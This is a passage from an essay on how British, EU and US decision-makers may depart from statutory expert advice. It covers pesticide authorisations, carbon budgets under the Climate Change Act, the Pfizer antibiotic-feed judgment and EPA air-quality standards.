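According to the Office for Environmental Protection's *Investigation Report* (2026), three expert bodies advised against authorisation for the 2023 and 2024 seasons: the Health and Safety Executive, the Expert Committee on Pesticides and Natural England. The first two thought that harm to bees could not be ruled out to a satisfactory level. Natural England was concerned about wild flowering plants as well as pollinators. The chief scientific adviser at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) agreed that the general ban was well justified. But he thought the Health and Safety Executive had overestimated some of the risks, and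 that the risk to bees from these two authorisations was likely to be acceptable. He did not say whether the minister should grant them.

Mark Spencer, then farming minister, granted both, on 23 January 2023 and 18 January 2024. Four days before the first, the European Court of Justice had ruled that article 53 did not permit emergency authorisations for seed treatments the EU had banned, but the ruling came too late to bind British courts.

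In his published reasons for 2024, Spencer addressed the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a possible harm before scientists are certain of it. He concluded that the principle "did not need to be applied", because the risks were "sufficiently low and were outweighed by the benefits". He did not mention the principle in his statement for 2023.

Weighing the benefits to growers against a risk to bees is a minister's job, and a qualified scientist partly agreed with Spencer about the size of that risk. A court might well have accepted this as a cogent reason for differing from the Health and Safety Executive, and after the Parole Board ruling he might not have needed one. His remark about the precautionary principle was harder to defend. The pesticides regulation rests on that principle. The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog created by the Environment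 Act 2021, takes the view that the principle applies when there is scientific uncertainty about a risk. A risk that looks low can still be uncertain, so calling it low does not address the uncertainty.

The watchdog began investigating in June 2024, after a complaint from the environmental law group ClientEarth. Defra eventually explained that Spencer had gone through the reasoning that the principle requires, and that by not "applying" it he meant only that he chose not to take more protective measures. The watchdog accepted this and made no finding against him on the point. This was generous, because the explanation does not fit the published words easily, and an earlier Defra letter had described the risks as "sufficiently certain and low", adding the element that the published reasons lacked. The watchdog acknowledged that it had not examined in depth how the reasoning was carried out,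 and recommended that future decisions refer to that reasoning clearly.

Ministers must also have due regard to an official statement of environmental principles when making policy. Defra argued that authorising one product on one application was not making policy, and the watchdog accepted this argument too. A challenger cannot rely on a duty to have regard if the decision falls outside it.

The watchdog found that the environment secretary, for whom Spencer was acting, had broken the law in four ways, all concerning protected wildlife sites. Sugar beet grows only within reach of four factories in eastern England, a region with many such sites. The government had not taken proper account of its duty to assess the effects on the most strictly protected sites, or taken appropriate steps to understand and avoid a known risk to them. It had made similar mistakes over sites of special scientific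 interest, a broader category with its own legislation. ClientEarth's *Defra found in breach of environmental law over bee-killing pesticide impacts* (2026) rightly presents this as a failure to consider protected areas. The watchdog did not find that Spencer had acted unlawfully by overruling his advisers, and it said it was not judging whether he should have authorised the product.

The 2017 habitats regulations tell the environment secretary to "secure compliance" with the EU's Habitats Directive, but tell other public authorities only to "have regard to" its requirements. The Environment Agency had this lesser duty in *Harris* (2022), a case about licences to take water near protected sites. The High Court held that the agency could not consider the requirements and then knowingly act against them, because no other public body could make up for its failure. This "considerably narrowed"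 the freedom to depart that a duty to have regard usually allows. A decision-maker can weigh Natural England's opinion and reject it for cogent reasons, but has much less room to depart from a legal obligation.

Defra records that the National Farmers' Union and British Sugar applied again in the summer of 2024. The minister, from a new government, refused in January 2025, citing "clear and abundant evidence" that the chemical was toxic to pollinators. The chief scientific adviser had used the same phrase about the two seasons Spencer approved. Nobody applied for 2026. Defra agreed to include protected sites in its assessment of emergency applications by November of that year, and the watchdog closed its investigation on that basis.

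## The Climate Change Committee and duties to publish reasons

A minister whose only duty is to have regard to advice can often reject it without explaining why. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers set limits on the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions, but they must publish their reasons if a limit differs from the one the Climate Change Committee recommends. The Home Secretary has no such statutory duty when she overrules the drugs council.

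The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body. About every five years, the Committee recommends a "carbon budget", a cap on the UK's total emissions over a five-year period that begins roughly twelve years later. Ministers have now set seven of these budgets.

### From the advice to the vote

The Act prescribes these steps:

1. The Committee recommends a level for the budget at least six months before the minister's deadline. It must give its reasons and publish them (section 34).
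2. The minister takes the advice into account, along with any representations from the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland (section 9(1)).
3. The minister lays a draft order before Parliament. If it sets a different level from the Committee's, the minister must also publish a statement of reasons (section 9(4)).
4. Both Houses vote on the draft, which becomes law only if both approve it (section 8).
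5. The minister prepares policies for meeting the budget and reports them to Parliament (sections 13 and 14).

Ministers must set each carbon budget by a date fixed in section 4, which was 30 June 2026 for the years 2038 to 2042. A minister who rejects the Committee's figure therefore has to propose another and justify it, whereas a Home Secretary can reject advice to reclassify a drug by doing nothing.

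The same duty to explain applies when a minister alters an existing budget (section 22(7)) or amends the country's 2050 target (section 3(6)). But section 3(6) applies only if the minister makes an order, so the Act would apparently not require an explanation if the Committee advised a tougher target and the minister kept the existing one.

Other sections protect the advice from ministers. Ministers control the Committee's grant and may give it guidance on what to consider and directions about how it works, but section 42(4) forbids them to direct the content of its advice.

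Section 10 requires the Committee to consider the same matters as the minister, including the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty as well as climate science. Its recommendation is therefore harder to dismiss than most expert advice, because an energy secretary cannot so easily say that the Committee dealt with the science and left the costs to him. The farming minister who authorised a pesticide for sugar beet, by contrast, could say that he was weighing growers' interests against a risk to bees.

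### The seventh carbon budget

The Committee published its advice on the seventh budget on 26 February 2025, recommending a cap of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042. *Review of the CCC's 7th Carbon Budget by the Climate Evidence Unit* (Garvey, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) summarises this as an 87 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040. Most of the cut would come from electric cars, heat pumps and electrified industry, but the Committee also wanted people to change their diets and flights to grow more slowly. It put the net cost at about 0.2 per cent of national income a year and expected household costs to fall by £1,400 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’*, 2025).

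Ministers took fifteen months to decide, and on 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid a draft order setting the budget at exactly 535 million tonnes. Section 9(4) therefore did not apply, but Miliband (2026) still gave reasons in a written statement. He said that this level would reduce the country's exposure to volatile fossil fuel prices, benefit jobs, health and nature, and fit the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

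He also published a 137-page impact assessment, which compared the 87 per cent cut with cuts of 83 and 89 per cent. According to Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, the government thought that an 83 per cent target risked too little investment, and that the country might miss an 89 per cent target and lose credibility. Evans suggests that ministers may have given these reasons with future lawsuits in mind. By late May a group called Carbon Reckoning had written to Miliband arguing that even 87 per cent fell short of the country's international obligations.

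The impact assessment also shows that a minister can accept a recommendation and still disagree with the findings behind it. The government put the net investment cost at about 1.2 per cent of national income a year, six times the Committee's estimate. It relied less on changes in diet and flying, so it would need more of the expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. It also expected the price of clean technology to fall more slowly. Section 9(4) covers only the level of the budget, so ministers did not have to disclose this disagreement. In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to the Government’s Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), the Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, welcomed the decision without complaining about the disagreement, and said that the government "must make its own pathway".

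The order then went to Parliament. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that on 23 June the Lords voted by 61 to 60 to add an expression of regret, which criticised the order for raising energy prices but did not block it. The next day the Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). MPs gave the sixth budget less scrutiny. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit's *Analysis* notes that it went to a small committee and never had a full Commons debate.

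### The yearly report and the reply

The Committee also reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course to meet its carbon budgets (section 36). By 15 October, the government must lay before Parliament a response "to the points raised" (section 37).

Ministers can extend that deadline by order, and they often need longer. In 2023 they extended it to 31 October (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report*, 2023). Miliband sent the following year's response on 17 December (*Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, 2024). Ministers made another extension order in September 2025 and published that year's response at the end of October.

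The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) covers 43 recommendations to the UK government, and the replies vary a good deal. The Committee wanted a policy to make the aviation industry responsible for reaching net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The response says the evidence shows that new fuels, technology and carbon pricing can achieve this by 2050 "without the need to limit demand". A reader who doubts that can ask to see the evidence. The Committee also wanted regulations to keep new homes off the gas grid. The government's summary reply said that a forthcoming building standard would help to make low-carbon heating the best option, but it did not make clear whether builders will still be able to connect new homes to gas.

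In another response, ministers rejected recommendations that they said would force families into costly lifestyle changes, as Holder reported in *'We have to be realistic'* for the trade publication BusinessGreen. The reason they gave at least makes the point of disagreement clear.

MPs can also use the yearly report to pursue disagreements that section 9(4) does not cover. In September 2026, the Environmental Audit Committee, a committee of MPs, called in the Climate Change Committee's chief executive. Its notice of the hearing, *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), listed the government's reliance on technology over changes in behaviour among the likely topics.

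### What judges have made of the Committee's advice

In *Plan B Earth* (2018), a charity and eleven citizens argued that the government had to tighten the Act's 2050 target, then a cut of at least 80 per cent, because the Paris Agreement had made it inadequate. The Committee had advised in 2016 that ministers did not need to change the target yet. Mr Justice Supperstone held that the minister was entitled to follow that advice and refused permission for the claim to proceed. The Court of Appeal also refused permission. In May 2019 the Committee advised a target of net zero, and Parliament adopted it the next month.

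The charity's scientific argument was stronger than its legal one. It is very hard to show that a minister acted irrationally by following a statutory adviser's reasoned advice. Similarly, councils that follow Natural England's advice usually win in court. Carbon Reckoning would face the same difficulty over the 87 per cent target.

Friends of the Earth and other groups had more success challenging the government's plans for meeting the budgets. In July 2022 the High Court (2022) ruled on the Net Zero Strategy, which ministers had published in October 2021. Officials had told the minister that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, but not how much each policy would contribute. Mr Justice Holgate held that without the figures for each policy, the minister could not properly judge whether the plan would work,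 as section 13 required. He did not require the quantified cuts to total 100 per cent, because a minister may rely partly on judgment for the remainder.

He also found the published strategy inadequate under section 14 because it left out information that Parliament and the public needed to assess the plan. Ministers had laid a long and detailed report before Parliament on time, but the judge still examined whether its contents met the purpose of the duty.

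The government published a new plan in March 2023, and the campaigners went back to court. In *Friends of the Earth and Ors v SSDESNZ* (2024), Mr Justice Sheldon held that the energy secretary had assumed every policy would deliver its emissions cuts in full, although his officials' papers described serious risks to some policies. The judge ruled against him because the evidence did not justify the assumption. A third plan followed in October 2025.

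The minister had not rejected the Committee's advice on the level of a budget in either case. The campaigners won by comparing the minister's conclusions with the papers he was given. The women's pension campaigners used the same method and came close to a trial over research that the minister in their case had not seen.

### How closely a court could examine the reasons

No minister has yet had to publish a statement under section 9(4), so no judge has decided what standard one must meet. If Miliband had chosen the 83 per cent option, a budget of roughly 700 million tonnes, and had published a single sentence saying that 535 million was unaffordable, there would have been no earlier ruling on whether that was enough.

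The minister would have published a statement, but it would probably not have met the usual standard for reasons, which must deal with the main points in dispute. The Committee had estimated the cost at 0.2 per cent of national income, and nobody could tell from his sentence whether he disputed that figure or thought even 0.2 per cent was too much. The ruling on the Net Zero Strategy supports this conclusion. Parliament has to vote on the draft order, and a statement is of little use to MPs if they cannot understand the disagreement from it.

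A court would very probably accept the minister's reasons if he instead set out his department's estimate of 1.2 per cent, explained why it was higher than the Committee's, and said that the country could not afford the cost. This is because he would be relying on detailed work by his own economists, and part of the difference comes from a political choice not to press people to eat or fly differently.

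A challenger would then look for mistakes in the estimate. According to Evans, recent government analysis assumed that electric cars would never be cheaper to buy than petrol ones, yet new electric cars in Britain are already cheaper on average. To win on a factual mistake, the challenger would have to show that the true fact is uncontentious, and the department could reply that average prices compare different kinds of car. The minister's own impact assessment would be more awkward for him, because it concluded that the 87 per cent target had the strongest overall case.

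It is less certain whether a minister would need "cogent reasons", as for rejecting the Ombudsman's findings. Since the Parole Board ruling of 2024, that depends on the Act. Section 42(4), which protects the Committee's advice, and the special duty to explain departures from it suggest that Parliament wanted ministers to start from the Committee's figure. But Parliament also required ministers who disagree to publish their reasons and ask both Houses to approve the result. A judge would probably treat that procedure as the main safeguard and apply the ordinary rationality test, while expecting the minister to answer the Committee's reasoning. So a court can judge whether the reasons are clear, complete and free of demonstrable error, but it is unlikely to ask whether they are persuasive.

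### Four other designs

Parliament has given other advisers weaker or stronger versions of this protection. The Social Security Advisory Committee examines proposed benefit regulations under the Social Security Administration Act 1992. The Low Pay Commission recommends minimum wage rates under the National Minimum Wage Act 1998. Under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, the Animal Sentience Committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered the effects of their policies on animals. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advises on vaccines, and the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 make some of its recommendations binding in England.

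| Adviser | Provision | What the minister must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Advisory Committee | Sections 172 to 174 of the 1992 Act | Lay its report before Parliament with the regulations, and give reasons for not following any recommendation | The minister can make urgent regulations first and refer them afterwards |
| Low Pay Commission | Sections 5(4) and 6(3) of the 1998 Act | Lay before Parliament the reasons for rejecting or changing its recommended rates | After the first regulations, the minister chooses whether to ask for a recommendation |
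| Animal Sentience Committee | Section 3 of the 2022 Act | Lay a response before Parliament within three months | The Act does not specify what the response must contain |
| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation | Regulation 2 of the 2009 Regulations | Arrange, so far as reasonably practicable, to carry out a qualifying recommendation | It must answer a question the minister asked and rest on an assessment showing cost-effectiveness |

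The social security scheme is the closest to the Climate Change Act and in one way stricter, because the minister must account for each recommendation he does not follow. The Social Security Advisory Committee can agree that a proposal need not be formally examined, so the scheme depends on officials being honest with it. In *Howker* (2002), officials obtained that agreement by describing a change to the incapacity benefit test as neutral, although it would disadvantage some claimants. The Court of Appeal held the change invalid.

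Ministers have sometimes gone further than the Low Pay Commission recommended. In March 2015 they announced an apprentice minimum of £3.30 an hour, when the Commission had proposed £2.80. That July the chancellor, George Osborne, announced a new "national living wage" of £7.20 for workers aged 25 and over, without first asking the Commission to recommend a rate. Because the Commission had made no recommendation for this rate, the Act did not require him to give reasons for departing from one.

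The vaccination regulations go further than a duty to give reasons, because they oblige the health secretary to carry out certain recommendations to vaccinate. This gives ministers a reason to be careful about what they ask the vaccination committee, since a favourable answer may oblige them to pay for a national programme. The regulations do not forbid a programme that the committee has declined to recommend. In September 2021 the committee declined to recommend covid vaccines for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it thought the health benefit too small. Ministers consulted the four chief medical officers, who also considered disruption to schooling and advised going ahead, and the programme began that month.

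### How often ministers depart from advice

Evans reports that no government has gone against the Climate Change Committee's advice when setting a carbon budget. For the fifth budget, the Committee recommended 1,765 million tonnes and ministers set 1,725 million, but the difference was the Committee's allowance for international shipping, which ministers left out. The UK Government's *Carbon Budgets* fairly treats this as agreement.

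Section 9(4) is one of several possible explanations for that record. A minister who accepts the Committee's figure can rely on its analysis, whereas one who rejects it has to produce an alternative that opponents will examine in detail. But ministers of both main parties supported the Act's aims for most of this period and might have chosen similar figures anyway. The Committee may also avoid recommending levels that it expects ministers to refuse. And a minister in 2026 risks much less politically by accepting a budget for 2038 than by limiting flights now.

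Governments have accepted the Committee's emissions totals but have been much more selective about its advice on policies to meet them, as their replies on aviation and family lifestyles show. Ministers must explain any departure from the advice on totals, but need only respond to the advice on policies. The pattern is consistent with a duty to explain departure being stronger than a duty to respond, but it is equally consistent with governments preferring to promise a distant target over doing something unpopular to meet it.

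No study seems to have counted how often British ministers depart from expert advice across different bodies, or compared advisers whose advice ministers must explain rejecting with those whose advice they can reject without explanation. Averchenkova (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, examined how people received the Committee's advice and how MPs used it, including in the carbon budget debates from 2009 to 2016. The study helps to show how advice enters political argument, but not what ministers would have done without section 9(4).

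A better test may come if a government that opposes the 2050 target takes office. It could loosen the seventh budget only if circumstances had changed significantly since Parliament set it (section 21). It would also have to obtain the Committee's advice and publish its reasons if it departed from that advice. Alternatively, it could ask Parliament to remove the duty. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* records that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the Act if she becomes prime minister.

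## The Pfizer case: scientific reasons in European Union law

No judge has yet ruled on how good a British minister's reasons must be for rejecting the Climate Change Committee's figure. European Union judges answered a similar question in 2002, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed. They held that an EU institution may reject its scientific committee's opinion only for reasons as scientific as the opinion.

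### An antibiotic in animal feed

For about thirty years European farmers had mixed the antibiotic virginiamycin into pig and poultry feed to make the animals grow faster. Doctors prescribed other drugs from the same family, the streptogramins, but not virginiamycin itself. The fear was that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the whole family and pass that resistance to bacteria in people.

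Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998, under a clause that let a member state suspend an additive on new evidence. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the Danish Veterinary Laboratory's report that supported the ban. The laboratory conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins and that there was no acute threat to public health. But it warned that doctors might need these drugs later, and that resistance arising on farms could by then have made them less useful.

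The European Commission asked the Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition for its opinion. On 10 July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It thought a full risk assessment was impossible without measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

In the same opinion, the committee accepted that resistance genes in farm animals were a potential risk to humans. It noted that resistant bacteria had turned up in 22 per cent of food from pigs and 54 per cent of food from poultry, and that a Dutch farmer and his chickens carried the same resistant strain. It was also concerned that hospitals might soon need streptogramins as a last resort against infections that other antibiotics no longer cured.

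Within weeks Denmark presented a new experiment in which a resistance gene had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. Until then the committee had known of such transfers in laboratory tests outside living animals. It replied only that the study brought no new information.

The decision eventually went to the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states. On 17 December 1998 it banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. In the preamble to *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998), the Council explained that doctors had to be able to rely on existing antibiotics because no new class was close to approval. It described the rat study as "major fresh evidence". It admitted that one Dutch farmer's case could not support general conclusions, but treated it as a sign that other cases might follow. The Council called the ban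 an interim precaution and told the Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000. It left four other additives on the market because doctors used no drugs related to them.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. The Spanish text of the court's judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), lists the United Kingdom among the governments that intervened on the Council's side.

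### Reasons at a matching scientific level

Pfizer lost. The court held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because scientists have no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. But paragraph 199 of the judgment, which *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) quotes in full, sets conditions for disregarding such an opinion. The institution must give specific reasons for its own findings by comparison with the committee's, and explain why it is disregarding them. Those reasons must be of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

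Suppose a committee reviews ten studies and concludes that an additive is harmless. An institution that disagrees could point to two studies the committee overlooked and explain why they change the estimate of the risk. Replying that the public is worried would be inadequate, because it does not address what the committee found. Merely asserting that the committee underestimated the risk would also be inadequate.

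The Council argued that this duty did not apply to it because the committee advised the Commission, not the Council. The court rejected this argument because the Council had not asked anyone else for an assessment and had adopted a Commission proposal that rested partly on the committee's opinion.

The court also had to decide which material the institutions could properly use. It made some of these rulings in a companion case decided on the same day, which the manufacturer of bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, brought and lost.

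| Material | Did the court accept it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the committee's opinion | Yes | An institution may use the analysis and reject the conclusion |
| The rat study | Yes | The institutions already knew enough about the subject to assess it |
| The committee's brief reply about the rat study | Not as a scientific opinion | The committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons |
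| An analysis of the rat study by a standing committee of national representatives | Not as scientific advice | They were not independent experts, and did not publish the analysis |
| Reports on resistance by international, EU and national bodies | Yes | They were reliable, and covered the same problem |

An institution can therefore rely on other experts, but they must be independent and their work must be open to inspection. It can also rely on new studies, even if the committee has dismissed them without explanation.

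An institution also has good reason to depart from an expert opinion that is shown to be flawed, and it may lose in court if it misses the flaw. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* describes how the Commission classified the white pigment titanium dioxide as a carcinogen on the advice of a committee at the European Chemicals Agency. The committee had relied heavily on one study without properly considering the density of the particles. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, holding that the Commission had made the same error by adopting the opinion. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that ruling in 2025. English public bodies that follow their expert advisers have usually been much safer from such rulings.

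### Why the Council met the standard

The Council and its scientific committee disagreed less than the outcome suggests. Both accepted that antibiotic resistance could spread from animals to people and that nobody knew how often it did. The committee wanted to measure the rate before any ban, and the Council did not want to wait. Whether to wait depends on how much risk a society will tolerate, which the court said was for the political institutions to decide.

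The Council and the committee did disagree about the science of the rat study. In July the committee had complained that Denmark had no new evidence of resistance passing from animal bacteria to those in the human gut. The study partly answered that complaint by showing a transfer inside a living gut, although it used rats and closely matched strains of bacteria. The committee had given no explanation for its view of the study, so the Council's view was at least as well explained.

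Pfizer also argued that resistance would do little harm because Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, new drugs might replace the streptogramins, and the resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that the Council was legislating for the whole EU, that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting very vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. It added that resistance is virtually irreversible, so waiting for proof would have defeated the purpose of acting early.

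This reasoning depends on the precautionary principle. In the companion judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to invoke the principle, and that the available data must adequately support the measure even if they do not prove the danger.

Legal scholars disagree about how demanding the judgment is. Paskalev reports that Joseph Corkin thought the institutions could nearly always satisfy it, while Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher thought it too burdensome. Paskalev himself argues that the court left the institutions a wide choice of what to do but was strict about how they justified it. That seems right, although the court was also forgiving. It said that the institutions could act without the committee's opinion on complex scientific facts only in exceptional circumstances, then found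 such circumstances in both cases.

Judges may be stricter where legislation requires consultation. The case note *Mowi Poland v European Commission* (2026) discusses a Commission rule that allowed businesses to hold certain chilled fish for no more than 96 hours before processing. The parent regulation required the Commission to consult the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, before making the rule, but the Commission had not done so. The General Court annulled the limit, treating consultation as a condition of the Commission's power to make it.

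### Approving what the scientists think unsafe

The Council was more cautious than its scientists. Paragraph 199 applies whenever an institution disregards an opinion, so on its wording a government that is less cautious than its scientists must also give scientific reasons. In practice that is harder, because the Council could cite uncertainty in support of its ban, while an institution that wants to allow a product despite a scientific warning has to overcome the uncertainty.

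For years, the second kind of case was also harder to bring. A manufacturer that lost its only market could challenge a ban, but environmental groups gained the right to challenge EU pesticide approvals only in 2021. Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) used that right to challenge the renewed approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide highly toxic to bees and aquatic life.

EFSA had identified four "critical areas of concern" about cypermethrin in July 2018. The ones ClientEarth lists are high risks to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and other insects and similar creatures living outside the treated field. In September 2019 EFSA published a further statement on ways to reduce the risks. The Commission renewed the approval in November 2021, with conditions. According to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, the Commission relied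 on measures that were supposed to cut spray drift, the pesticide that blows off the field, by 99 per cent. PAN Europe asked the Commission to reconsider, and sued when it refused.

The General Court dismissed the claim in February 2024. In a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Commission must take EFSA's conclusions into account but is not bound by them, and may renew an approval despite critical concerns if it imposes measures to reduce the risk. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) adds that the General Court required solid evidence that those measures would make the product meet the legal safety criteria. The judges thought the Commission had such evidence.

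On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice disagreed. PAN Europe's lawyer, Antoine Bailleux, says the ruling requires the Commission to explain in detail why it is renewing a substance despite EFSA's critical concerns. The Commission cannot answer a warning about bees or frogs by citing protective measures that nobody has shown to be realistic. EFSA had found no safe use of cypermethrin under realistic conditions and, according to PAN Europe, had never validated the 99 per cent figure. The court also faulted the Commission for failing to examine the long-term toxicity of at least one product containing cypermethrin. This is the winning side's account, but the official summary at the head of the French text of the judgment also lists realistic conditions of use among the issues.

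The Commission's argument depended on whether farmers could keep almost all spray within the field, which is a factual question. The argument looked scientific because insects and streams beyond the field would face much less danger if farmers could do this. Without evidence that they could, however, it does not answer EFSA. In *Pfizer*, by contrast, the Council had relied on an actual experiment.

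The two cases suggest that EU law requires at least as much of a government that is less cautious than its advisers as of one that is more cautious, and probably more. Part of the difference comes from the pesticides regulation, which allows approval only for products that meet its safety criteria. In a field without such criteria, a government that accepted its scientists' estimate of a risk and chose to tolerate that risk might need only political reasons, because EU courts let politicians decide how much risk is acceptable.

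PAN Europe's victory did not take cypermethrin off the market, because the court annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider the approval, not the approval itself. PAN Europe complains in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* that the Commission took seven months to respond and then opened a lengthy review instead of withdrawing the approval.

### How this differs from English law

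English and EU judges are similarly reluctant to overturn the outcome of a decision. In *Pfizer* the court asked whether the Council had made a "manifest error", misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and it refused to choose between the competing scientific views. An English court reviewing the rationality of the ban would probably have upheld it too.

The main difference is that the EU treaties require the institutions to state reasons for their legal acts, whereas English common law imposes no general duty to do so. Jacqui Smith's decision to move cannabis back to Class B resembles the Council's ban because she too preferred caution to her advisers' view and cited scientific uncertainty. Under the *Pfizer* rule she would have had to publish a case about stronger strains that was scientifically comparable to the drugs council's report, but English law let her defend the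 decision in Parliament without one.

EU judges also give less weight than English judges to the legislation behind the adviser. The Commission had set up the animal nutrition committee by its own decision, and the directive on feed additives let the institutions withdraw an authorisation without consulting it. In England, under the 2024 Parole Board ruling, those facts would count against any requirement stricter than rationality. The EU court required scientific reasons because the question was complex and scientific and the ban could seriously harm a company's legal position. The same reasoning could apply to newer advisers, such as the EU's scientific panel on AI.

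EU judges would probably have scrutinised more closely the British decisions to allow a banned pesticide on sugar beet. In England the farming minister, Mark Spencer, could probably have relied on the view of his department's chief scientific adviser. After *Pfizer*, an EU court would also have asked how independent the adviser was of the department, and whether he had published an analysis to weigh against those of the three expert bodies that disagreed.

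A judge who has to compare the "scientific level" of two documents may end up deciding which is better science. Paskalev argues that the *Pfizer* judges avoided this by checking whether the Council's conclusions followed from its evidence, without deciding whether the conclusions were true. English judges make much the same check when they look for a demonstrable flaw in the reasoning. Mr Justice Jay called the Kent panel's conclusion on egg freezing irrational. It would very probably have failed under *Pfizer* as well, because the panel never answered the case for the national guideline.

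## American air-quality and vaccine advisers

The Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain why if it proposes an air-quality standard that differs in an important respect from its scientific advisers' recommendation. Congress imposed this duty by statute, whereas EU judges decided for themselves how good an institution's scientific reasons had to be. The EPA's Administrator, a presidential appointee with powers much like a British minister's, sets the standard.

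American courts also review most federal decisions under a general test of whether they were "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that the agency overlooked something important or failed to explain itself adequately. This resembles English rationality review, except that an American agency must usually have given its reasons when it made the decision.

### Fine particles

The EPA must limit common air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". The US Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost in setting these limits. The EPA's Administrator appoints the seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which recommends where to set each limit.

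Fine particles come mainly from engines, power stations and fires, and studies link them to heart disease, lung damage and early death. In 2006 the agency cut the limit on their average concentration over a day from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre, but left the yearly limit at 15. The committee had advised a yearly limit of 13 or 14. The agency's staff had said that if the yearly limit stayed at 15, the daily limit should be in the middle or lower part of a range from 25 to 35.

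Several states and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to these standards. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the court said it would give the agency an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data, but it sent the yearly limit back for reconsideration.

The advisers had relied partly on studies from Phoenix, a California county and eight Canadian cities that linked short periods of pollution to ill health in places where the yearly average was below 15. The agency did not dispute the results, but said only that it was "more appropriate" to use short-term studies for the daily limit and long-term studies for the yearly one. The court held that this did not adequately explain why the short-term studies were not relevant to the yearly limit. In 1997 the agency had used such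 studies to set the yearly limit, and had said that a yearly limit would probably reduce short-term risks more reliably than a daily one.

The dispute mattered for a city where the air stays at about 15 micrograms all year and almost never reaches 35. Such a city meets both limits, but its residents breathe moderately polluted air nearly every day. The committee had warned about cities like this. The agency replied that when peaks fall, ordinary days get cleaner too, as they had in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the study it cited attributed the improvement there largely to controls on other pollutants. A city that already met the daily limit would also have no peaks above that limit to cut.

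The judges also rejected the agency's treatment of children. A study in Southern California had linked fine particles, at levels below 15, to lasting lung damage in children. The agency set it aside because it covered one region and no other study had tracked children's lung growth over time. An earlier study of 24 cities, which measured lung function only once, had found a similar link, though it was not statistically significant below 15. The agency's own scientific review had treated the two studies as supporting each other. The judges concluded that the agency had discounted both "too hastily".

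The agency won on other points. The court accepted its approach to long-term exposure, which was to set the yearly limit a little below the average pollution in two large long-term studies. The court also let it decline to rely on its own risk assessment, which the committee had used, among other evidence, in recommending 13 or 14. The agency could therefore reject some of its advisers' evidence, but it had to deal adequately with the rest.

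The judges refused to consider an argument that the agency's lawyers first made in their brief, because courts review the reasons an agency gave when it acted. They also ignored a letter the committee had sent just after the Administrator signed the rule. A British department can sometimes strengthen its case by making a fresh decision with new evidence, as the justice secretary did with Karl Oakley. An American agency can also make a fresh decision with new evidence after a court sends a rule back, but it cannot use that decision or evidence to defend the original rule.

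A post on the law blog Legal Planet, *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), pointed out how much weight the court gave to agency staff as well as outside advisers. Judges defer to the EPA largely because of its scientists, so an Administrator who has overruled both the committee and the agency's staff has a weaker claim to that deference.

The 2006 limits on fine particles (PM2.5) stayed in force while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reconsidered them, so that the public kept some protection, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA's 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS* (2009). The EPA cut the yearly limit to 12 micrograms per cubic meter in December 2012.

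### Ozone

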